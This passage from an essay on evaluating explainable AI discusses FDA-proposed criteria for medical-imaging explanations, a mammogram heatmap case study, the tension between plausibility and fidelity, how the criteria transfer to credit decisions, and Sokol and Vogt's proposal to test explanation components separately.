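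### Keeping a shared core

Other researchers have tried to separate the parts of an evaluation that every application can share from those that depend on the setting. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, did this for medical imaging at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. They propose four criteria:

- Consistency: similar images should produce similar explanations.
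- Plausibility: the explanation should match what experts know, such as where a tumour is.
- Fidelity: the explanation should be faithful to the model.
- Usefulness: the explanation should improve people's performance of the task.

They add a scorecard on which a manufacturer reports the results, the audience, the task and the method's known limits. In a case study, they used 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained a lesion, to compare two ways of making heatmaps for a model that looks for breast lesions. The heatmaps changed noticeably when they altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. One method highlighted the lesion much better than the other.

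The case study covers the first three criteria, which software can measure, but not usefulness, which has to be tested with clinicians. The trials with clinicians suggest that good scores on the first three would not guarantee usefulness. Kayser and colleagues found that medically correct explanations made wrong advice more convincing, so a high plausibility score could even be a warning sign if the model is often wrong.

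Plausibility can also conflict with fidelity. A heatmap that highlights an elderly patient's bones as evidence of pneumonia is implausible, but it may accurately represent a biased model. A regulator should want to see that map, and a low plausibility score could have kept such a model from reaching the clinicians who failed to notice the problem. A manufacturer that tried to improve the score by choosing a method with more sensible-looking maps would only hide the fault.

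Two of the criteria would transfer easily to credit. The reasons in a refusal letter should not change completely because the applicant earns one dollar more, and they should be the reasons the model used. Plausibility would not transfer, because American lenders must give their real reasons even when those seem odd, such as the age of a car. Usefulness matters in every domain, but a clinician's accuracy with an explanation does not show whether a refused applicant could use one to find an error.

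In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) divide an explanation system into the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the chart or text that presents this information, and the way people exchange questions and answers about it. They recommend testing the parts separately, each with suitable methods, then in groups, and finally as a complete system. Some findings would hold only in the setting of the test, and others more widely. Over time, researchers could build a library of tested parts for assembling explanations in new applications.

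A bank and a hospital that both use SHAP could share tests of whether the software calculates its scores correctly, and spend their own money on finding out whether loan officers and doctors can use the scores. Dividing the testing this way would save a lot of work. It is also compatible with the philosophical position that domains share some constraints on explanation but not all.

The parts don't always behave independently, though. In the chest X-ray study, text caused less over-reliance when a saliency map accompanied it, and testing the text alone would not have shown this. Sokol and Vogt allow for this by including tests of the complete system, but those are the expensive tests. Sokol and Vogt also overestimate how much has already been tested. They suggest that new algorithms for counterfactuals would need only technical checks, because researchers have already tested counterfactuals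 thoroughly with people. Yet according to the survey mentioned in the credit case, few counterfactual methods have been tested with people. Even a thorough test of whether people understand counterfactuals would not show whether Rosa could use one to get her loan.
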